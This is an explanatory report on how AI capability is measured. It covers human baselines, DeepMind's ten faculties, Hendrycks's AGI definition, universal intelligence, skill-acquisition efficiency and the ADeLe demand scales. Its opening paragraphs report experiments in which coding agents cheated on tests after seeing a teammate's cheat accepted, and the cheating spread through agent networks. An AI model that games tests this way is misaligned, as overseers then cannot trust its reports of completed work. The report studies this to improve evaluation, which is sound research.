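Cheats could spread even after an AI reviewer had caught them. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but the code also shows them a method that works. Warnings from honest agents helped most before a cheat was accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, and 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

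The experiments give strong evidence that exposure to an accepted cheat matters, but less evidence of how widely the result applies. The first 14 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the series. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of the comparison group. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference largely disappeared, at 39% against 32%.

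Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Even with these limits, an evaluator who had tested GPT-5.6 Luna only on its own would have badly misjudged how it behaves in a team.

### How exploration misleads

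A model that explores another model may share its blind spots. It may not think of the tasks that would expose them, and it may accept a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake. Lu and colleagues found that repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, and took this as a stable signature of the model being tested. The similarity could also come from the exploring model's habits. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to analyse failures, including Claude's own. The researchers acknowledged the problem and released every analysis so that others could repeat the work with a different model.

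Explorer models may also overlook useful information they have already seen. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in agents' working environments. In over 90% of attempts on one benchmark, agents saw a description of a command that returns the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Some may have ignored it because using it looked like cheating. That concern hardly applies to *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), in which only one of twelve models turned odd observations in a simulated world into discoveries.

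People tend to pass on the most striking findings, and these are especially likely to be errors. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of 1,330 tasks as failed, it would create about 13 false weaknesses, and those on easy tasks would stand out most. Two of the examples that Lu and colleagues highlight look doubtful on a close reading. In one, GPT-4o was credited with correctly describing a solid object from three flat views. The side view showed a triangle on top of a rectangle, but GPT-4o described a square pyramid, whose side view would be only a triangle.

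The other is a supposed failure to follow simple instructions. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in its answer. A program that followed the steps literally would have given the same answer, because capitalizing had already changed "dog" to "Dog".

Failing to find an ability or weakness is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose 20 experts each try 50 prompts, and a weakness appears on one prompt in a thousand. Even if the prompts are a fair sample, the chance that nobody sees the weakness is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Automated search covers more but may still be far from complete. In one such search, about 20% of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds.

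### Turning a finding into a test

To test a finding, the evaluator states it as a claim that could turn out to be false, then checks the claim on new tasks. In the "dog" example, GPT-4o may have dropped the last instruction, or it may have treated capital letters as significant. Asking it to replace "Dog" with "Cat" would distinguish between the two explanations. If it still left the word unchanged on many such tasks, the first explanation would become more likely.

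*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates this for agents. After a failure, a language model describes the error and the condition thought to trigger it. The program then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the condition but change details such as subject or file format. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved its report, a sibling might involve querying a database and saving the result. An explanation passes if the error recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three.

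Of the 94 explanations that the program tested on enough siblings, only 20 met the standard. For 48, the error recurred on none of the siblings, and for 26 it recurred too rarely. The standard is fairly lenient, because a sibling counts if the error recurs in just one of several attempts. With three siblings and three attempts at each, an error that an agent makes 30% of the time would meet the standard about 73% of the time. A pass shows that the error recurs, but every sibling keeps the suspected trigger, so showing that the trigger causes the error would take a control experiment.

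The new tests may be faulty. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an earlier system for finding failures in language models, was designed partly because ambiguous prompts and wrong answer keys can look like model failures. Huang and colleagues' checks rejected about two thirds of 1,451 attempts to build a test, most often because an agent could score without doing the intended work.

Evaluators should also specify the claim before they see the new results. In *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a program records in advance which cases a claim covers, which direction the effect should take and how large it must be. In a case study on reading charts, the program took 26 measurements of the model's behaviour. If none were really related to failure, independent tests at the usual 5% level would still flag at least one about 74% of the time. The program therefore corrects for the number of tests, and one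 measurement remained statistically significant after the correction.

But Liu and colleagues tested their explanations on the same cases that had suggested them, and used unseen cases only to test repairs. A successful repair does not confirm the explanation behind it either. On an audio benchmark, one repair raised accuracy on unseen cases from 43.0% to 60.2%, although none of the proposed explanations had passed its test.

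Cloos and colleagues tested their island findings by giving the agents new goals and editing their notes. After they deleted every mention of the mid-jump throw from one agent's notes, it took 19 minutes to land a cube on the highest point, up from 60 seconds. Another agent had built unusually low towers, which could have looked like a weakness of the model. Its notes contained a false claim that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them. After the researchers deleted that claim, the agent built taller towers.

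## Comparing a system with people, ability by ability

Once evaluators have a sound test of an ability, they still have to decide what counts as doing well on it. They usually compare the system with people. A single scale of intelligence would hide how uneven a system's abilities are, so several groups divide intelligence into human faculties, test the system on each, and compare its results with people's. A system might be better than 95% of people at recalling facts but better than only 20% at noticing its own mistakes.

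### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's version of this method. It draws ten faculties from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and switching between approaches. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Each faculty covers narrower abilities. Memory, for example, includes remembering to buy milk when you reach the shop. The paper defines each faculty by what a system can do, so any mechanism that keeps track of information counts as memory.

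The system first attempts a broad set of private tasks that isolate each faculty and vary in difficulty and format. An independent party checks the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks. Finally, for each of the ten faculties, the evaluator calculates the percentage of people the system outperforms. These percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real work. They suggest the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as a more demanding standard, rather than the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty around the best score is hard to estimate. Their three example profiles describe hypothetical systems. They think evaluators need better tests, especially of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, before anyone can profile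 a real one.

A system exactly at the median on all ten faculties equals or beats half of people on each faculty, but far fewer on all ten at once, because few people are below the median at everything. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, the system would equal or beat only about 9% of people on all ten. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample, which is true of each faculty separately but not necessarily of all ten together.

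Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often keep the inner workings secret and the model alone may behave differently from the product. But a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent. Tools can also change what a task measures. For example, a question about a historical date tests search rather than memory when the system looks up the answer online.

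They attribute the uncertainty in each score to badly written or repetitive tasks, tasks that don't isolate the intended faculty, and randomness in the system's output, which can produce very different results on the same task.

Some AI abilities have no human counterpart, such as perceiving with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, or generating an image directly. Text is a borderline case because people read through sight or touch, while a language model receives text directly. Burnell and colleagues propose that AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person reading it. They expect later versions of the list of abilities to cover more nonhuman ones.

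### Collecting a human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks as the system, under stated conditions. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They chose this level of education because real-world tasks often need knowledge that people acquire by growing up and going to school. Participants should get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the system.

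A system's percentile depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose a system outperforms 60% of adults who finished school and 90% of those who didn't, and a fifth of all adults didn't finish. Its percentile is then 60 by the DeepMind rule, but 66 among all adults.

Small samples give only a rough percentile. With 100 randomly chosen people, a system that appears to be at the median could be anywhere from about the 40th to the 60th percentile. If it beats all 100, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that it would beat at least about 97% of the population.

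Careless participants lower the human baseline and make the system look better, so it helps to pay for correct answers and include a few very easy questions that catch people who aren't reading. The evaluator should fix the rules for excluding participants in advance, since removing low scorers afterwards raises the baseline. Participants working from home may ask a chatbot for the answers. If each person gets one attempt, the fair comparison is with the system's average attempt, because using the best of several would give it an advantage.

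### A Definition of AGI and its scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fixed standard instead of a percentile. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It scores an AI in ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities into broad and narrow ones according to which test scores rise and fall together. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 would be AGI.

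| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
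| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, and not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting and moving a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 is on a scale where 100 represents mastery of every domain, which many educated adults presumably lack. The score tables include no human results, so the total doesn't show what percentage of people GPT-5 outperforms. Each domain is capped at ten points, so a system that far exceeds people at mathematics gets no extra credit. Language models write faster than anyone, but GPT-5 got only 3 points for speed because most of the speed tests involve images, sounds, reaction times or a mouse pointer. DeepMind's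 list of ten faculties leaves out speed, partly because it depends on hardware.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and people grade the answers by hand. Evaluators can therefore use fresh questions and better tests as they appear, which helps against contamination. But two graders may give the same system different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system's strengths can hide its gaps, which they call "capability contortions". A model that stores nothing from one day to the next can seem to remember a project if its user pastes the whole history into each conversation. A search tool can make up for a model's unreliable recall of facts. They consider these workarounds brittle, and expect pasting in the history to require too much computation for work that builds up over weeks.

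A critic might reply that people use workarounds too, such as keeping diaries and looking things up. DeepMind's approach tests the whole system and ignores mechanism, so a workaround that reliably does the job counts as an ability. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use the system. The gap hidden by the workaround matters more to someone predicting how the system will perform when the history gets too long or the search tool is missing, and they would need to test it without the workaround.

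As of August 2026, the official page by Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores on this definition only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced in September that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, he gave no definition or test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with many proposed tests and found that nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the dimensions those tests cover.

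The closest comparison with people came from the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, where Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to AGI Society, ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games also test learning only within a session. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accepts Huang's conclusion under its own definition but writes that what Astra learns "dies with the run". If so, Astra may still have the gap in long-term memory storage that GPT-5 had, but Forrester's claim is a judgement, not a score on the memory tasks.

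### Abilities that current tests leave out

A profile can show weaknesses only in faculties that have been tested. The title of *Cognitive Dark Matter* refers to mental processes that shape human behaviour but leave few traces in the data used to train AI. The paper lists six areas: metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (inferring an explanation, possibly a new one, from observations), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. The list overlaps with the gaps that Burnell and colleagues found in metacognition, learning and social cognition.

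The researchers surveyed 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when launching Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They used a language model to sort the benchmarks into three tiers according to the least developed AI function each one tests. Nearly all fell into the middle tier, which covers functions such as planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles and τ²-bench, where a model works with a customer who needs support.

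This result is less surprising given that the tiers reflect how far AI research has explored each function. The last tier contains the "rarely explored" functions, so few tests of them are likely to exist. The survey also covers only what three companies chose to publish in late 2025. It is good evidence that launch announcements omit these abilities, but weaker evidence that models lack them.

As an example of the second claim, the researchers asked three leading models, ten times each, to build a web page for practising three chess positions with checkmate in one move. None did so reliably. The models could program a board with draggable pieces, but they often filled it with invalid puzzles. In one case the model could have checked the positions with a chess library that its program already used. The researchers see this as a failure of metacognition, though they expect later models may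 fix this particular fault.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* also compares how success rates fall for people and models as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeed about half the time on 90-minute tasks and about 20% of the time on 16-hour tasks. On the curve the paper fits to models since GPT-4, a model that also succeeds half the time at 90 minutes would succeed only about 3% of the time at 16 hours. The paper suggests that people do better because metacognition lets them notice and correct their errors. But the human curve pools people of different skill, which flattens it even if no individual recovers from mistakes, so the comparison can't show that metacognition is the cause.

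### Combining the abilities into one score

Suppose system A scores 95 and 20 on two abilities, and system B scores 60 on both. With equal weights, B wins 60 to 57.5. If the first ability counts for 60% of the total and the second for 40%, A wins 65 to 60. The ranking flips when the first ability's weight passes about 53%, so two evaluators who almost agree about its importance can disagree about which system is better.

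A geometric mean penalizes uneven scores. With two equally weighted abilities, it is the square root of their product, so A gets √(95 × 20), or about 44, while B still gets 60. To match B, A would need a weight of about 71% on its stronger ability. A geometric mean suits work that needs both abilities at once, such as understanding a client's request and remembering it the next day. An ordinary average is better when strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other.

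The units also matter. If the scores are percentiles, an evaluator could convert them to an IQ-style scale, on which one standard deviation is 15 points. A's scores become about 125 and 87, which average 106, while B's average is 104. A now has the higher average even with equal weights, because very high percentiles are further apart on the IQ scale than those near the middle.

In some tests, a subject's weight depends only on how many questions it has. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) points out that MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A simple average over all the questions therefore counts law nearly six times as heavily as chemistry.

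GPT-5's total of 57 depends on how the ten domain scores are weighted and averaged. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20%, and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40% equally, it would score 74. A geometric mean would give it zero because it has no points for memory storage. GPT-4 would also get zero, so the total would hide all the progress between the two models. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They note that a system could reach 90% overall with no points for memory storage, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

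### The dispute over human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues defend human tests by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Psychologists have also spent decades learning to isolate human abilities, and no comparable research exists for machines. Another argument is that most jobs were designed around what people can do, so a system that lacks a common human faculty will probably fail at some of them.

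The argument from jobs gives evaluators a reason to test human faculties, but it doesn't show that the scores predict how well a system will work. Burnell and colleagues write that researchers still have to demonstrate how each faculty relates to practical performance, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation.

Sühr and colleagues object to using human tests on AI systems because each test is designed for a particular population. Its makers try out questions on a sample of the people it is meant for and keep the ones that track the trait they want to measure. In a different population, the same questions may track something else, or nothing. An AI system may therefore get a score for a trait it does not have.

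Their main requirement is measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the trait, y is a level of that trait, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. For example, a puzzle fails the requirement if a person and a model reason equally well but the model scores lower because it receives the picture as a table of digits.

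Researchers can't observe a trait directly, so they estimate how closely the answers to each question follow it. Sühr and colleagues gave a standard personality questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times and compared the results with those of 470 people. One question, about whether the test-taker is inventive, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers to it, but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

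That experiment shows how to check a test, but it is weak evidence against tests of ability. It used a personality test and an old model, and it treated repeated runs of that model as if they were different people. Those runs may vary mostly by chance, in which case no trait would explain much of the variation.

More generally, the same paper points out that a program can get a humanlike average score while ignoring the questions. Personality questionnaires usually include some questions worded in the opposite direction, and their scores are reversed. If half are reversed, a program that answers 4 out of 5 every time gets an average of 3, close to a typical person's.

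An older objection is that developers can prepare for human tests. Chollet (2019) observed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that they can work out the general solution to a type of puzzle themselves and write it into the program. But he still wanted to use psychologists' methods for designing tests to build new tests for AI. Sühr and colleagues take a similar view and suggest looking for traits that distinguish AI models from one another, even if those traits mean nothing for people.

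Much of the dispute is about what a score means. Giving people and a system the same 200 puzzles under fair conditions shows who solves more of them, even if the puzzles measure different things in each. Saying that the system has the reasoning ability of a person at the 90th percentile is a much stronger claim, because it requires evidence that the puzzles measure the same thing in both. The critics are right that neither framework has yet provided that evidence.

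### When a percentile helps

A system's percentile among people is most informative when someone has to choose between the system and those people for a particular job. An insurer deciding who should assess claims would learn a lot from how the system ranks among the insurer's own staff on a fair sample of claims, but little from how it ranks among adults in general. A system could outperform 99% of adults on contract law and still be worse than every lawyer, because lawyers make up less than 1% of adults.

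Percentiles exaggerate small differences on tasks that nearly everyone can do. If 90% of people answer all 50 easy questions correctly and a system misses one, the system scores 98% but ranks below 90% of people. The error rate is more useful here, and one failure in 50 may still be too many for a task the system will repeat thousands of times. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 prompts that checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time.

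A percentile can't distinguish between systems that are better than everyone in the sample. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer both outperform all people at long multiplication, so they have the same percentile, although the supercomputer is vastly faster.

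## Measures that do not take people as the standard

An evaluator needs a scale that continues past the best human score to distinguish a calculator from a supercomputer, since both beat people at arithmetic. Universal intelligence averages a system's results over every environment a computer could simulate. Skill-acquisition efficiency measures how little knowledge and practice a system needs to learn something new. Demand scales rate how much of each ability a task requires, and evaluators then find the level at which a system fails half the time. People still choose the environments, the starting knowledge or the rating rules, and those choices can reintroduce human bias.

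### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, the paper describes every test as an exchange between an agent and an environment. At each step, the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar when it is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are heavily biased and change its guess.

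Their formula adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence. The agent, π, is a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

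The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. The weights must be unequal, because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests reward it too. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

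Complexity differs from difficulty here. A complex world that gives the agent the full reward whatever it does is easy, but it still gets a low weight because it is complex.

The formula favours agents that do fairly well in many environments over agents that excel in a few. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it plays only chess and chess has a small weight. A crude agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it does slightly better than chance in a huge number of simple environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the greatest expected reward, would get the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score. They suggest that people might not score especially high compared with some learning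 programs, because much of the human brain specializes in handling information from human senses.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable and warns that this makes a practical test hard to build. An evaluator can still estimate the score by generating random programs, testing the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting the results by program length.

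*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. This matters in practice because an environment with a short program need not be common or important. Hospitals, for example, would take a long program to describe, so they would barely affect the total score even if the evaluator were interested in hospital work.

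### The choice of reference computer

Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric" because they base it on computation rather than on any species' abilities. But K depends on the reference computer, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, but each bit can double or halve a weight.

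Suppose there are only two environments. Agent X earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent Y earns 0.3 and 0.9. If the first environment's program is three bits shorter, that environment counts eight times as much, and X wins 7.3 to 3.3. On a computer where the second environment's program is three bits shorter, Y wins 7.5 to 1.7.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals can be as extreme as one likes. For any agent that a computer can run, some reference computer gives it almost the highest possible score. A version of AIXI that is ideal under one reference computer can score close to the minimum under another. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Hutter also co-wrote the paper that proposed the measure.

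Their proof uses a reference computer that puts nearly all the weight on one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows a particular rule, but gives no more reward after the first departure. An agent therefore does well if it follows the rule and badly otherwise. An AIXI built on this weighting would also follow the rule, unless its prospects were already very poor. It would therefore never discover that departing from the rule is harmless in the real world.

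An evaluator is unlikely to choose such a contrived computer, and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference computers would make little difference to the ranking of highly capable agents. They may well be right, but evaluators would need a way to decide which computers are simple or natural, and Leike and Hutter wrote that no answer was in sight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI can overcome a bad starting belief if it also explores. Exploration improves the agent, but an evaluator still has to choose the weights used to score it.

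Universal intelligence is the most serious attempt to answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that there is no neutral way to weight goals and environments. Leike and Hutter's result largely supports the objection. The formula defines intelligence without reference to people, but someone still has to choose the weighting, and that choice can determine how systems rank.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a test that evaluators could run in practice, which they describe in *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013). It starts with very simple environments and adjusts their complexity and speed to the subject's performance. The evaluator can stop at any time, and a longer session gives a more accurate result. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, the test uses only environments chosen to distinguish between subjects. Its score reflects the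 complexity and speed of the environments the subject can handle.

A single test was meant to cover machines, people and other animals. Each subject gets the same task, through an interface suited to it. A person who can move only their eyelids might answer by blinking, while an animal might need food as a reward. A fair interface does not add or hide information about the task.

A task can be harder in one format than in another, even when both contain the same information. People would probably find the ARC puzzles much harder as tables of digits than as coloured grids. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognize that translating between two interfaces can itself take computation.

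In the first trial, people and some standard learning programs did the same exercises, and the people did not clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They had good reasons to doubt the prototype, which did not adapt to the subject, used simple patterns, and included no social behaviour. But their conclusion also relies on the belief that people are more intelligent than those programs. If a test counts as valid only when people beat simple programs, people are still the standard, though only for checking the test.

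### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence gives credit for results however the agent came by them. A program with stored solutions to the million simplest environments would score well without learning anything. *On the Measure of Intelligence* treats skill as a product of intelligence, so Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, the efficiency for one task is:

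efficiency = (skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The evaluator then averages this over a chosen range of tasks. Generalization difficulty is how far the test departs from what the system was prepared for. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system has before it begins, including rules a programmer wrote into it. Experience is the relevant information it gains from practice.

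Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 80 at a new card game with a generalization difficulty of 1. System A starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge and uses 10 units of experience, so its efficiency is 80/20, or 4. System B starts with the same knowledge but needs 150 units of experience, so its efficiency is 80/160, or 0.5. If A had started with 150 units of built-in knowledge about cards, its efficiency would also have been 0.5. Counting prior knowledge therefore removes the advantage of writing the solution into the program.

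*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) concludes from this definition that general intelligence is a matter of degree, since a more intelligent system can learn a broader range of skills from the same preparation.

Legg and Hutter's formula also gives fast learners higher scores, because slow learners miss rewards while they are learning. But they chose not to count computing resources. They argue that a rat with human-level problem-solving would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. Chollet's ratio also leaves out computing resources, since its denominator counts information rather than processing.

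Chollet defines the quantities in the ratio with algorithmic information theory, so nobody can compute them exactly. A practical test has to control them instead. It can give every system the same few examples and require only knowledge that all the systems are likely to have. ARC-AGI-3 tries to do this with unfamiliar games.

It is difficult to measure how efficiently a language model learns, because developers rarely publish their training data and outsiders can't tell how much relevant experience the model has had. Comparisons with people are also difficult because human brains owe much of their structure to evolution. If an evaluator counts all of a model's training text but ignores what people inherit, people will look more efficient than they would if the evaluator counted both.

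Chollet explicitly keeps people as the standard. He argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, so general AI should be compared with people and start from similar knowledge. This makes the ratio less useful for a system whose starting knowledge is very unlike ours.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. A hospital choosing software to read scans, for example, doesn't need to settle this question, because it wants accurate readings and has little reason to care how many scans the software learned from. Efficient learning becomes important when the work keeps changing and the system must learn on the job.

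### Scales for what a task demands

None of these measures lets an evaluator predict whether a system will succeed at a particular task. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) aim to do that by placing tasks and systems on the same scales. They call their collection of rated test items ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

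ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The last two measure difficulty that comes from how unusual the item is and how long it would take. Each scale runs from 0, where the item doesn't require the ability at all, to "5+". For example, the classic psychology question about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has secretly moved it might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess, because multiple-choice options make a question easier.

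Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each scale, with three examples at every level, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample and discussed their larger disagreements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 usually count as good.

To estimate a system's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the items on which no other demand is higher than the demand on that scale. They work out the success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, as METR does with task length. The ability is the level at which the system succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, the curve is:

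p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

Here p is the chance of success, a is the system's ability and d is the task's demand. On a task with demand 3, a system with ability 4 has a 73% chance of success, one with ability 3 has a 50% chance, and one with ability 2 has a 27% chance. With a slope of 2, the 73% and 27% would become 88% and 12%. The fitted curves are steep for attention, so a system usually fails a task slightly above its level. They are much flatter for knowledge of the social sciences.

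An ability estimated this way should change much less than an average score when the mix of items changes. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the relevant natural-science items right, and its estimated ability was 4.3. If the test had contained 500 copies of each of the hardest items, the model's average score would have fallen below 40%. But its success rate at each difficulty level would have been the same, so its estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3.

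Item response theory, the usual statistical method for human exams, uses similar curves but estimates each item's difficulty from many test-takers' results. Psychologists can rely on it because human populations change slowly. With AI, each new generation of models can change the estimates, and an item no one has attempted has no estimated difficulty. ADeLe rates items by their content, so an evaluator can rate a new task before any system has tried it. A system's measured ability also doesn't depend on which other systems took the test.

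### What the scales explain and predict

The scales help explain scores that seem to conflict. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem demands levels of only 2, 1 and 0 respectively, while OlymMATH Hard demands about 4 and sometimes 5. Researchers who disagree about whether language models can reason may be testing different levels of reasoning.

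Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the 20 benchmarks measure what their makers claim. A good benchmark should place a wide range of demands on the intended ability and low demands on everything else. None of the 20 met both criteria. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to measure medical calculation, but its scores depend heavily on whether a model can scan the supplied information.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Each program uses the 18 ratings and the guessing number to estimate the probability that its model will succeed on a given item. The researchers report accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

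| Items to predict | AUROC | Average error of the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. The ratings therefore have a modest advantage on new tasks and a larger one on new benchmarks. But a score of 0.75 means the program still ranks a failure above a success in one pair out of four. That is useful for deciding which of several models should get a question, but too weak to be the only safeguard where a mistake would be serious.

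The program is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can use the ratings in any way that improves its predictions. Its accuracy shows that the ratings contain useful information about difficulty, but not that subtracting demand from ability, as in the simple curve, is the right way to use them. Zhou and colleagues also discarded about 12% of the remaining items because two AI graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers, so the test set has fewer hard-to-grade items than real work does.

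ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, but it has very few good items at level 5 or above, and some of the ability estimates beyond 5 come from extending the fitted curve. The most capable model in the study, OpenAI's o1, is now about two years old and already got 84% of the items right. Without harder items, this version of ADeLe would probably have the same problem as any saturated test when used on the best models of late 2026.

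The scales' levels are also tied to human ability. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(L−1) can solve an item at level L: nearly everyone at level 1, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues based this partly on education statistics and have not yet calibrated it by testing people. A task that few people can do, such as multiplying two twelve-digit numbers in their heads, may be easy for a machine.

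This bias does less damage than the choice of a reference computer, because evaluators can check whether the predictions come true. If what is difficult for humans were unrelated to what is difficult for machines, the ratings would not predict success on new benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* proposes that humans, animals and machines may all share a moderate number of basic abilities to different degrees. So far the evidence comes only from language models, which learn from human writing. Human ideas of difficulty may work less well for a system trained on something else.

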